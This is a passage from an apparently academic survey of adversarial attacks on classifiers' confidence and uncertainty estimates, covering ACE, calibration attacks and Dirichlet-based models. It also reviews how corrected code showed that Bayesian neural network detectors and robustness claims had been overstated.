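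Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use a ReLU network's internal state for defence. Let z be the list of inputs to a hidden layer, and let v be the unit vector along its negative part. Then

max(0, z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

because subtracting the component along v removes exactly the negative part. Applying this to every layer writes the network as a fixed affine map plus a correction that depends on the input. With L layers, the correction responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input, and a forward pass supplies everything needed to compute them. The formula is exact at the input itself but generally not across its linear region, because v combines all the units that are off into a single direction.

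On MNIST, attacks succeeded on 28.0% of images. When Johnson and Rim removed these few directions from the perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.2%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. Training the network to respond less along these directions gave about the same robustness as 40-step PGD training with less than an eighth of the computation, but only for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length. PGD training was better for larger perturbations. For a typical MNIST digit, the 1.2% limit is roughly 0.1, compared with the 2.0 at which the linear-region attack revealed the weakness of Mądry and colleagues' network. Johnson and Rim measured robustness with AutoAttack, although Croce and Hein had designed rLR-QP for this kind of network.

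## Attacks that change the confidence and keep the predicted label

The attacks described so far aim to change the model's predicted label. An attacker can also keep every label the same and change only the confidence. An operator who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept will then reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

### How ACE works

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack of this kind, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It lowers the model's confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong. For each image, it works as follows:

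1. Query the model for its label and compare this with the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its label with respect to the image, and keep only the signs.
3. If the model is right, subtract ε times the signs from the image, which moves it towards the decision boundary. If the model is wrong, add them, which moves it away.
4. Query the altered image. If the label is the same as before, stop.
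5. If the label has changed, halve ε and return to step 3 with the original image. After 15 attempts, leave the image unaltered.

Steps 2 and 3 are FGSM with the confidence in place of the loss. For example, the linear digit classifier with 784 weights of size 0.02 might label one image correctly, with a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, and another incorrectly, with a confidence of 0.62. With ε = 0.1, the first image's score would fall by 1.57 and its label would change, so ACE halves ε. The score then falls to 0.22 and the confidence to 0.55. ACE can use the full ε on the second image because it moves that image away from the boundary, and the confidence rises to 0.89. The attack therefore makes a system that answers only when the confidence is above 0.7 reject the first image, which it would have accepted, and accept the second, which it would have rejected.

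### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Accuracy can't show this damage, so Galil and El-Yaniv measure how well confidence ranks the predictions. Sort n predictions from most to least confident, and let rₖ be the share of errors among the first k. This is the risk an operator takes by accepting only those k, and k/n is the coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average risk over all coverages:

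area = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

Suppose a model makes four predictions and only the least confident one is wrong. The error rates among the one, two, three and four most confident predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, so the area under the risk-coverage curve, computed as their average, is 0.06. If an attack makes the wrong prediction the most confident one, the error rates become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area rises to 0.52 while accuracy stays at 75%.

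The area under the risk-coverage curve depends only on the error rate and the order of the predictions, ranked from most to least confident. For a large test set with error rate r, the area is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) if every error comes last, r if the order is random, and r + r ln(1/r) if every error comes first. EfficientNetB0, an image network that misclassifies 22.3% of ImageNet photographs, could therefore have an area anywhere from 0.027 to 0.558, with 0.223 for a random order. Its area without an attack was 0.069.

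### What ACE did to softmax confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv used ACE to attack five ImageNet networks on 50,000 photographs. With white-box access, ACE used each network's own gradient. With query access, it used the gradients of ten separately trained ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for labels. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve at different perturbation budgets, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column shows the largest possible area at each network's error rate.

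| Network | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Query access, ε = 0.005 | Query access, ε = 0.05 | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.067 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.566 |
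| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.617 |

At the larger white-box budget, the attack came close to producing the worst possible ranking on every network. EfficientNetB0's most confident 20% of predictions were almost all wrong. The attack did less damage with query access, but at ε = 0.05 it still made every network's ranking worse than random. The damage was greatest on ResNet50, presumably because the ten substitute networks had the same architecture.

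The smallest of these budgets may be unrealistic. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase it when the attacker saved the image as an ordinary file. Even at ε = 0.005, ACE's halving reduced the average white-box change to between 0.0018 and 0.0026, about half a step. The white-box results therefore apply most clearly to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network. The attack with query access at ε = 0.05 does not have this problem.

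In other respects, the danger is greater than the table shows, because ACE takes a single step and can overshoot. A larger budget therefore sometimes does less harm. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking many small steps instead, as PGD does.

### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles of ResNet50 networks resisted ACE better than a single network, but mainly at small budgets:

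| Number of ResNet50 networks | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets several predictions from one network by running it repeatedly with a random selection of units switched off. The operator can use the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a direct attack, which followed the gradient of this entropy over all the runs, and an indirect attack, which followed the gradient of the softmax confidence of a single run with every unit on. For MobileNetV2 with 30 runs and ε = 0.005, the direct attack raised the area from about 0.095 to 0.588, and the indirect attack raised it to 0.623. The indirect attack was usually stronger at this ε, although for VGG16 with ten runs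 it reached only 0.408, compared with 0.521 for the direct attack. It was also stronger when the operator used the variance between runs as the uncertainty, so an attacker may not need to know which measure the operator has chosen.

SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output, trained together with the rest, that decides whether to answer. Galil and El-Yaniv trained two versions on CIFAR-10 and measured the error rate among accepted images, always accepting the same share of images:

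| SelectiveNet built on | Share accepted | Errors, no attack | Errors, attack on the extra output | Errors, attack on softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

The ResNet18 version misclassifies 5.17% of all images. If all of these were among the 64.8% of images that are accepted, the error rate on accepted images would be 7.98%. The indirect attack at ε = 0.005 nearly reached this limit, so practically every misclassified image was accepted. The same is true of the VGG16 version, for which the limit is 8.30%.

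Adversarial training gave mixed results. An adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 had an area of 0.145 at a white-box budget of 0.0005, half that of the ordinary network. At 0.005 its area was 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.553. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training doesn't help significantly, but they tested only one adversarially trained network.

### What the attacker has to know

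ACE needs a gradient, from the target model or from substitutes, and the target's predicted label for each altered image. It also needs the correct label of every input, because it raises or lowers the confidence depending on whether the model is right. An attacker who chooses a few photographs by hand can easily supply the correct labels, but Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that needing them is a weakness for large-scale attacks.

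The ACE paper suggests using another accurate model's predictions in place of the correct labels. If this substitute wrongly treats a correct prediction as an error, ACE raises the confidence of a correct answer, which improves the confidence ranking and weakens the attack. The damage would therefore depend on how well the substitute identifies the target's errors. This is harder than being accurate on average, since two models often make the same mistakes.

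Some attackers don't need to know the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that uses a model to approve loans and grants only the approvals in which the model is most confident. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test this attack or the version that uses a substitute for the labels.

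### Pushing uncertainty up or down for its own sake

An attacker who doesn't know which predictions are right can still raise the model's uncertainty on every input, or lower it on every input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classifies such attacks by the harm they cause.

An underconfidence attack makes a system abstain needlessly. If a hospital uses uncertainty to decide which automated tumour outlines a doctor should check closely, the attack makes the doctor spend time on clear cases. If everything looks unreliable, people may stop using the system. An overconfidence attack makes people trust predictions they shouldn't. For example, a program that counts people in video of a crowd may count too few in poor light. The police would know to disregard the number if its uncertainty were high. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty,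 they may rely on a count that is far too low and fail to prevent a dangerous crush.

Both attacks have the same form. The attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises or maximises the uncertainty U(x + δ), whether or not the label is correct. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, using 150 steps of PGD with three different objectives:

- The minimum variance attack reduces the variance between the members of an ensemble or between dropout runs.
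- The stabilising attack raises the average probability of the class that the model already predicts.
- The auto-target attack, which Carlini and Wagner had devised to evade a detector, raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class.

The stabilising attack worked best overall. It reduces disagreement as well as entropy, because the average probability can't be close to 0 or 1 unless the members agree. For example, if two networks give a class an average probability of 0.99, neither can give it less than 0.98. The auto-target attack is slower because it must move the input across the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high, before uncertainty falls.

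On CIFAR-10, ensembles of five networks and networks trained with dropout started with similar uncertainty. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the attacks reduced the variance to about 10⁻⁴ for dropout and 10⁻⁶ for ensembles, and Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. This seems to conflict with Galil and El-Yaniv's result because the two studies measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv compared how well ensembles and single networks ranked predictions, at budgets of at most 0.005 in the white-box tests. Ledda and colleagues compared the size of the variance in ensembles and dropout, at budgets up to 0.031. A smaller variance does not by itself make a ranking worse, since dividing every input's variance by 100 leaves the order unchanged. Randomness may also have protected dropout somewhat, because the attacker can compute the exact gradient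 of five fixed networks but can only sample the dropout runs.

Ledda and colleagues found that the ranking failed when they perturbed foreign images mixed in with ordinary ones. At large enough budgets, the models rejected ordinary images before foreign ones.

They also attacked DUQ, a network that measures uncertainty by the distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre. DUQ is similar to the RBF networks that Goodfellow and colleagues had found to lose confidence under FGSM. Since the same distance determines the label and the uncertainty, moving an input's features towards the wrong centre produces a wrong label with low uncertainty.

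#### Segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so it produces a map of uncertainties. Ledda and colleagues applied their attacks to such a model with a budget of 2/255. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes from one pixel to the next, and the minimum variance attack had difficulty lowering it there.

They therefore designed an attack that pushes every pixel towards the most common class in the predicted map, usually the background. This removes the objects along with their edges, and it lowered the uncertainty across the image. This attack does change labels. In a medical system, the predicted map could show no tumour and low uncertainty, giving the doctor no reason to look again. The evidence is preliminary, with only two example images, but it shows that the easiest way to lower uncertainty in segmentation may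 also be harmful.

### The range of uncertainty an attacker can reach

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, added an objective for the underconfidence attack. With C classes, it minimises

−(1/C) Σₖ ln pₖ,

which is lowest when every class has probability 1/C. They then define an input's uncertainty span as the highest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget minus the lowest. In their account, every other uncertainty attack is a way of choosing points within this range. For example, ACE goes towards the top for correct predictions and towards the bottom for wrong ones, so a model with narrow spans should resist it too.

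The span doesn't require the label to stay the same, so an attacker who must preserve the label may not be able to reach all of it. The span is also hard to measure because PGD may miss the true extremes. The measured span is then too narrow and the model looks safer than it is, just as a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

When there are only two classes, robustness to label changes is closely related to robustness to attacks that raise entropy, because entropy is highest on the decision boundary. An attacker who can change the label within the budget can also reach the maximum entropy, since the path to the altered input crosses the boundary. Overconfidence attacks have no such link with the boundary.

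### Attacks on calibration

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) study attacks that make a model's confidence differ as much as possible from its accuracy. They measure this mainly with the expected calibration error. This is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each group of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

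They describe four attacks, all of which reject any change that alters the predicted label:

| Attack | Objective | Does it need the correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Minimise the gap between the two largest probabilities | No |
| Overconfidence | Minimise 1 − p for the predicted class | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | Underconfidence where the model is right, overconfidence where it is wrong | Yes |
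| Random confidence | Move each input's confidence towards a randomly chosen value | No |

The maximum miscalibration attack follows the same rule as ACE. Suppose a model with K classes has accuracy q. In the worst case, every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and contributes an error of 1, and every correct prediction has a confidence of 1/K and contributes 1 − 1/K. The calibration error is then

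(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

For a model with 100 classes and 80% accuracy, this is 0.992. An attacker may find it hard to get near that figure with the underconfidence objective above, because two classes with a probability of 0.5 each already satisfy it. If every correct prediction ended with a confidence of 0.5, the error would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. To reach 0.992, the attacker would have to make all 100 classes almost equally likely.

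The same arithmetic shows why overconfidence attacks look mild on this measure. If the 80% accurate model made every prediction with a confidence of 1, its calibration error would be only 0.2. But Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage people's trust in a system and their performance with it.

Obadinma and colleagues tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and the Caltech-101 object photographs. They built the attacks on PGD for white-box access and on Square Attack for query access. With few queries, the underconfidence, maximum miscalibration and random attacks all raised the calibration error to very high values without changing accuracy. The random attack should do less damage than the maximum miscalibration attack, but an operator may find it harder to notice because its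 confidences are less extreme.

### Dirichlet-based models

An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class, while a Dirichlet-based model outputs a positive number αₖ for each class k, which works roughly like a count of the evidence for that class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the αs. The distribution is wide when α₀ is small, so a small α₀ signals high epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles and dropout need several forward passes to estimate uncertainty, but a Dirichlet-based model needs only one.

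For example, the outputs (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the first represents 100 times as much evidence. An attacker who turned the first into the second would change neither the label nor the predicted probabilities, so only an operator who monitored the evidence would notice.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked uncertainty estimates using FGSM or PGD within an ℓ2 budget. The attacks make in-distribution inputs look out-of-distribution, or the reverse. They report that Dirichlet-based models with standard training are not robust to either attack, so an attacker can cause a model to abstain needlessly or lead users to trust predictions they shouldn't.

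Ordinary attacks on the label also made the uncertainty less useful, although they didn't target it. Kopetzki and colleagues scored how well four models' uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones under PGD. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect separation. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Model | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.2 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 1.0 |
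|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| PriorNet | 92.9% | 60.5% | 37.6% | 24.9% |
| DDNet | 97.6% | 78.3% | 18.1% | 0.8% |
| EvNet | 97.9% | 57.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

Much of the fall comes from lost accuracy. With this score, a random ranking gets a value equal to the proportion of examples in the target class. The figures make sense only if that class is the correct predictions, and a strong attack leaves very few of those. The table can't show how much of the fall comes from worse uncertainty estimates.

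A separate test avoids this problem by measuring whether uncertainty distinguishes attacked images from unaltered ones. Under PGD, it mostly failed to do so, even for larger perturbations. In one example, a model correctly labelled a photograph of a frog, then labelled altered versions as a deer or a bird with similar or greater evidence. PostNet and DDNet detected FGSM examples more reliably, so testing with FGSM alone would have made their uncertainty look more useful than it was.

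Kopetzki and colleagues argue that flagging such images is only the second-best outcome. A person can still see the frog, so a good model should label it correctly. A model that abstains avoids an error, but the attacker has still stopped it from answering.

### Lower entropy under ordinary attacks on CLIP

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack lowered CLIP's predictive entropy, although none of them targeted it. Each attack also reduced CLIP's average accuracy over the 16 datasets from 64% to below 6%.

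The way CLIP computes probabilities may partly explain why the entropy fell. It measures the similarity between an image and a text description of each class on a scale from −1 to 1, divides by a temperature of about 0.01, and applies the softmax function. When two classes are tied, each has a probability of 0.5. If an attack makes the image more similar to one of them by 0.05, the difference between their scores becomes 5 and that class's probability rises to 99.3%. An attack that continues after the label changes therefore needs to move the image only slightly further to turn an uncertain error into a confident one.

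## Bayesian neural networks and dropout as detectors of adversarial examples

An ordinary network bases its confidence on a single set of weights, so an attacker has only one network to mislead. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages the predictions of many networks, and an attacker must push most of them towards the same wrong label to cause a confident error. From 2017 onwards, several groups reported that this made BNNs good at flagging adversarial examples or hard to fool with them, but much of their evidence came from weak attacks or faulty code.

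### How the methods estimate uncertainty

Before training, the designer chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

The factor p(D | w) is large when a network with weights w fits the data well. To classify an input, the model draws n sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predicted probabilities. Nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so each method approximates it in its own way:

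- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while and records where it ends up, with a correction for errors in the calculated path. If this runs long enough, the recorded weights are exact samples from the posterior. According to Feng and colleagues, HMC is the gold standard but is limited in practice to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.
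- Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)). The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises distance from the prior.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) applies the same idea to the functions that the network computes instead of to its weights.
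- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, with its random units switched off in each run, is variational inference with an unusual q, according to its inventors.
- A deep ensemble has no explicit posterior, but the operator can treat its members as if they were samples from one.

With any of these methods, the operator can use either the total predictive entropy or only the epistemic part to decide whether to accept an answer.

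### An ideal model with no adversarial examples

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a model has no adversarial examples if its output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged, and its confidence is low on any input far from the valid ones.

The proof starts from the fact that a continuous model's output can't change much within a small enough distance of a training point. The model therefore stays correct close to the training data, and further away it rejects inputs as uncertain. The first condition prevents the model from achieving this trivially by rejecting everything except exact copies of its training images, because the model must treat all transformed versions of a training image like the original. In the two-spheres problem of Gilmer and colleagues, for example,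 a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point per sphere to classify every other point correctly.

This result depends on Gal and Smith's narrow definition of an adversarial example, which covers only inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, say with a probability above 0.9. An attack that makes a two-class model assign a probability of 0.6 to the wrong label does not count. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model will reject harmful inputs, not that it will classify them correctly. It also assumes that no training input has two different labels.

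To test the idea, Gal and Smith built a synthetic version of MNIST for which they could calculate how probable each image was. With HMC, epistemic uncertainty was high for improbable images, including the adversarial ones. With dropout, they found "holes", improbable regions where uncertainty was low, and designed a gradient-free attack that searches for them. These holes are evidence against relying on dropout, although Gal and Smith also proposed a way to reduce the problem.

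In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) object that it is unclear how to check the first condition in practice. The symmetries of two spheres are known, but nobody has a complete list of the transformations that turn one photograph of a cat into another.

### Gradients that cancel

Bortolussi and colleagues made a different argument for robustness, which several of them had conjectured in a 2020 paper led by Ginevra Carbone. They assume that the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space:

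1. A network with zero loss everywhere on this surface has no loss gradient along it, so any remaining gradient points away from the surface.
2. The data don't determine how the function behaves away from the surface. For every infinitely wide network that fits the data, there is therefore another that fits equally well and has the opposite gradient in those directions.
3. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, their gradients cancel in the average, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

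For example, suppose that x₂ is zero for all the data, and that the posterior contains two networks with scores 2x₁ + 10x₂ and 2x₁ − 10x₂. At the input (1, 0), both give the correct class a probability of 0.88. An attacker who knew only the first network would lower x₂ to −0.3, which reduces that network's probability for the correct class to 0.27. But the second network's probability rises to 0.993, so the average is 0.63 and the predicted label stays the same. The two networks also disagree strongly, which a detector could flag.

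Equal weights in step 3 are not guaranteed, so Bortolussi and colleagues proved the cancellation by using the fact that an infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ). Suppose that K depends on the dot product x·xᵢ and that the data lie in a linear subspace. The slope in a direction v perpendicular to that subspace is then

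Σᵢ cᵢ K′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ) = 0,

because v·xᵢ is zero for every training point. The same holds for similarities that depend on distance.

They checked this on a small regression problem with data along a line. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for HMC and 0.123 for an ordinary network. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD failed on 33% of images against an ordinary network, 51% against one trained with variational inference and 86% against one trained with HMC. But the HMC network classified only 91.4% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary one. ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, was also less effective against the BNNs.

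### Detection experiments and the break of the dropout detector

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed and tested a dropout detector that flags an input if the network's outputs vary too much from run to run. The same year, Li and Gal reported that the epistemic uncertainty of dropout networks could distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. Rawat and colleagues reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, but Feng and colleagues point out that Rawat's group tested only the FGSM attack on MNIST.

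Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, confirmed that Feinman and colleagues' detector works against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. On MNIST, it caught 96% of examples made with FGSM and another early method, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of examples made with the ordinary CW attack. Those examples can lie just past the decision boundary, where switching off a few units easily changes the predicted class.

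They then designed an attack whose objective covered both the classifier and the detector. The detector measures how much the random runs disagree, so the attacker needs an input that nearly every run assigns to the same wrong class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), a paper on a competing detector, reports the equivalent figure for CIFAR-10, a 2% detection rate for the dropout detector.

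The randomness of dropout made the attack somewhat harder. An attacker who doesn't know which units will be off must find a perturbation that works for almost any random choice of units, and this perturbation has to be larger than one that fools a single fixed network. But the detector's high success rate had depended on the attacker not trying to evade it.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, revived the case for dropout by testing it on a more realistic task. They added dropout to a ResNet-50 that distinguishes photographs of cats from those of dogs, and attacked it with FGSM and an iterated attack. According to Feng and colleagues, Smith and Gal reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular might help detect the altered photographs.

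### Errors in the earlier code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several of these claims. They found three problems in the cats-and-dogs experiment:

- The network's normalisation layers were in training mode, in which they use statistics of the current batch of images. Smith and Gal had evaluated ordinary, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which kind of image a batch contained.
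- The noisy images had pixel values up to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them look alike. The network had very low uncertainty on them, which made the detector's results look too good.
- The code applied the softmax function twice. A BNN averages probabilities, so it has already applied softmax, but standard attack software expects raw scores and applies it again.

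The third error shrinks the attacker's gradient. For example, applying softmax a second time turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. With two classes, the gradient keeps its direction, so FGSM and PGD become weaker mainly when the gradient is small enough to round to zero. With more classes, the direction changes too.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, the ten-step attack at a budget of 10/255 defeated the detector. Rejecting the most uncertain photographs no longer raised accuracy on the rest, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. They also tried a stronger attack that first fools the network with dropout turned off and then takes 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the full model. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

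The code behind the gradient-cancellation experiments also applied softmax twice. In addition, it averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. The scores were so large that many of these gradients came out as zero. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under attack:

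| Method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the reported figures, both networks appeared slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern as a sign of gradient masking two years before the 2020 paper.

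A third claim concerned a 2021 method by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty during training to make BNNs more robust. Their code computed each gradient from one randomly drawn network. It also set PGD's step size to at least 10,000 with a budget below 1, so every step jumped to the edge of the allowed region. At a budget of 0.16, correcting the attacks lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from an already low 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD.

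### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with HMC, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and FSVI. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Each attack step used ten networks drawn from the posterior, and each final prediction averaged the outputs of 100.

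#### Labels

The first task was ordinary classification. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The models were small convolutional networks for the first two datasets and, for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, which was too large for HMC.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| MC dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
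| Mean-field | 99.2% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| FSVI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The BNNs were no more robust than the ordinary network. These budgets are large enough to break almost any undefended model, so a smaller benefit might not show up. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller budgets with a range of training settings, and again found no marked advantage for BNNs.

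#### Detecting adversarial examples

A model does less harm by abstaining than by giving a wrong label, so the second task was selective prediction. Half of the test images were ordinary and half were adversarial, and the model first rejected the images it was least certain about. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results.

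If the attack fools the model on every adversarial image and a perfect detector rejects those images first, accuracy at rejection rate r is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches 0.5, and 100% from then on. The average is 84.7%. A detector that rejects all the ordinary images first averages 15.3%, and random rejection gives 50%. (The paper puts the two extremes at 87.5% and 12.5%, because it treats the curves as straight lines.)

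They also designed an attack for this test, called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to make the label wrong and another 40 to lower the total uncertainty, while staying within the same budget around the original image. Unlike ACE, it uses the model's own prediction instead of the correct label.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
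| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Ordinary PGD is designed only to change the predicted label, yet it made most of these detectors perform worse than random. It keeps raising the loss of the averaged prediction after the label has changed, and that loss becomes very high only when nearly all the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer. The attack therefore also removes the disagreement that these detectors rely on.

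FGSM examples, by contrast, usually remained more uncertain than ordinary images, so a detector could still find many of them. This explains why earlier researchers who relied on FGSM saw uncertainty rise under attack. Bekasov and Murray also found in 2018 that adversarial examples for HMC-trained networks tended to have high uncertainty, but they studied a simplified synthetic problem. In each case, it matters whether the attack was designed to produce a confident error or just any error.

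HMC on MNIST is the exception in the table. Its detector scored 60%, which is better than random rejection but far from reliable. HMC samples may differ from each other more than the samples of the methods that need less computation, which would make it harder to get them all to agree. The 60% is only an upper bound, and the MC dropout results on MNIST show that PGD+ was not always the strongest attack. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC fell below 50%. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open how a larger one would perform.

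#### Detecting foreign inputs

In the third task, half of the test images came from a different dataset, so the model should have rejected them. For example, Feng and colleagues mixed pictures of clothing with the digits for the MNIST networks. They perturbed only the images from the other dataset to make the model less uncertain about them.

Before the attack, all four methods averaged about 84% on MNIST, close to the best possible result. PGD lowered the average to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the others. On CIFAR-10 mixed with photographs of house numbers, the three methods that could run on the larger network fell to about 15.3%, the worst possible value. The attacker had not altered the CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the models rejected almost all of them before any of the house numbers.

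#### Rules for testing a BNN

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they had found into recommendations for future tests:

1. If the model is random, attack the loss of its average prediction, not the average of the separate losses.
2. Make sure that the attack doesn't apply softmax to probabilities.
3. Fix the normalisation layers during the test, but leave dropout and other random parts on.
4. Watch the size of the gradients, which should not vanish while the attack is trying to change the label.
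5. Increase the budget to see whether the attack eventually succeeds. If the model survives, attack a single network or a few fixed ones from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks.
7. Attack everything the operator relies on, including the uncertainty estimate.

Other papers may have overstated robustness in similar ways. The code for Wicker and colleagues' 2021 method of adversarially training BNNs contained both the double softmax and the wrong average. Feng and colleagues report that, with these errors, an HMC network appeared to have 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1. They estimate its true accuracy at about 6%.

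### Why the theorems did not protect real networks

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments on gradient cancellation but not the theorem. The theorem relies on several assumptions, and the most important for images is probably that the data lie in a linear subspace.

Where that assumption holds, the protection can be real and not just gradient masking. Suppose a Gaussian process measures similarity by K = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2s²), where s is a fixed length. Moving an input a distance t perpendicular to the subspace adds t² to its squared distance from every training point. This multiplies every similarity, and so the average score, by exp(−t²/2s²). The score shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so in a two-class problem with the boundary at zero, the label stays the same for any t.

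Real images don't fit this description well. The smallest linear subspace containing all the MNIST training digits includes nearly every direction in pixel space, except for some pixels near the edge that are always blank. The theorem therefore covers almost none of the changes an attacker would want to make. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the cancellation should still hold approximately on a curved surface if only nearby training points affect the prediction. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and they acknowledge that a tiny gradient with meaningful signs could still produce effective attacks.

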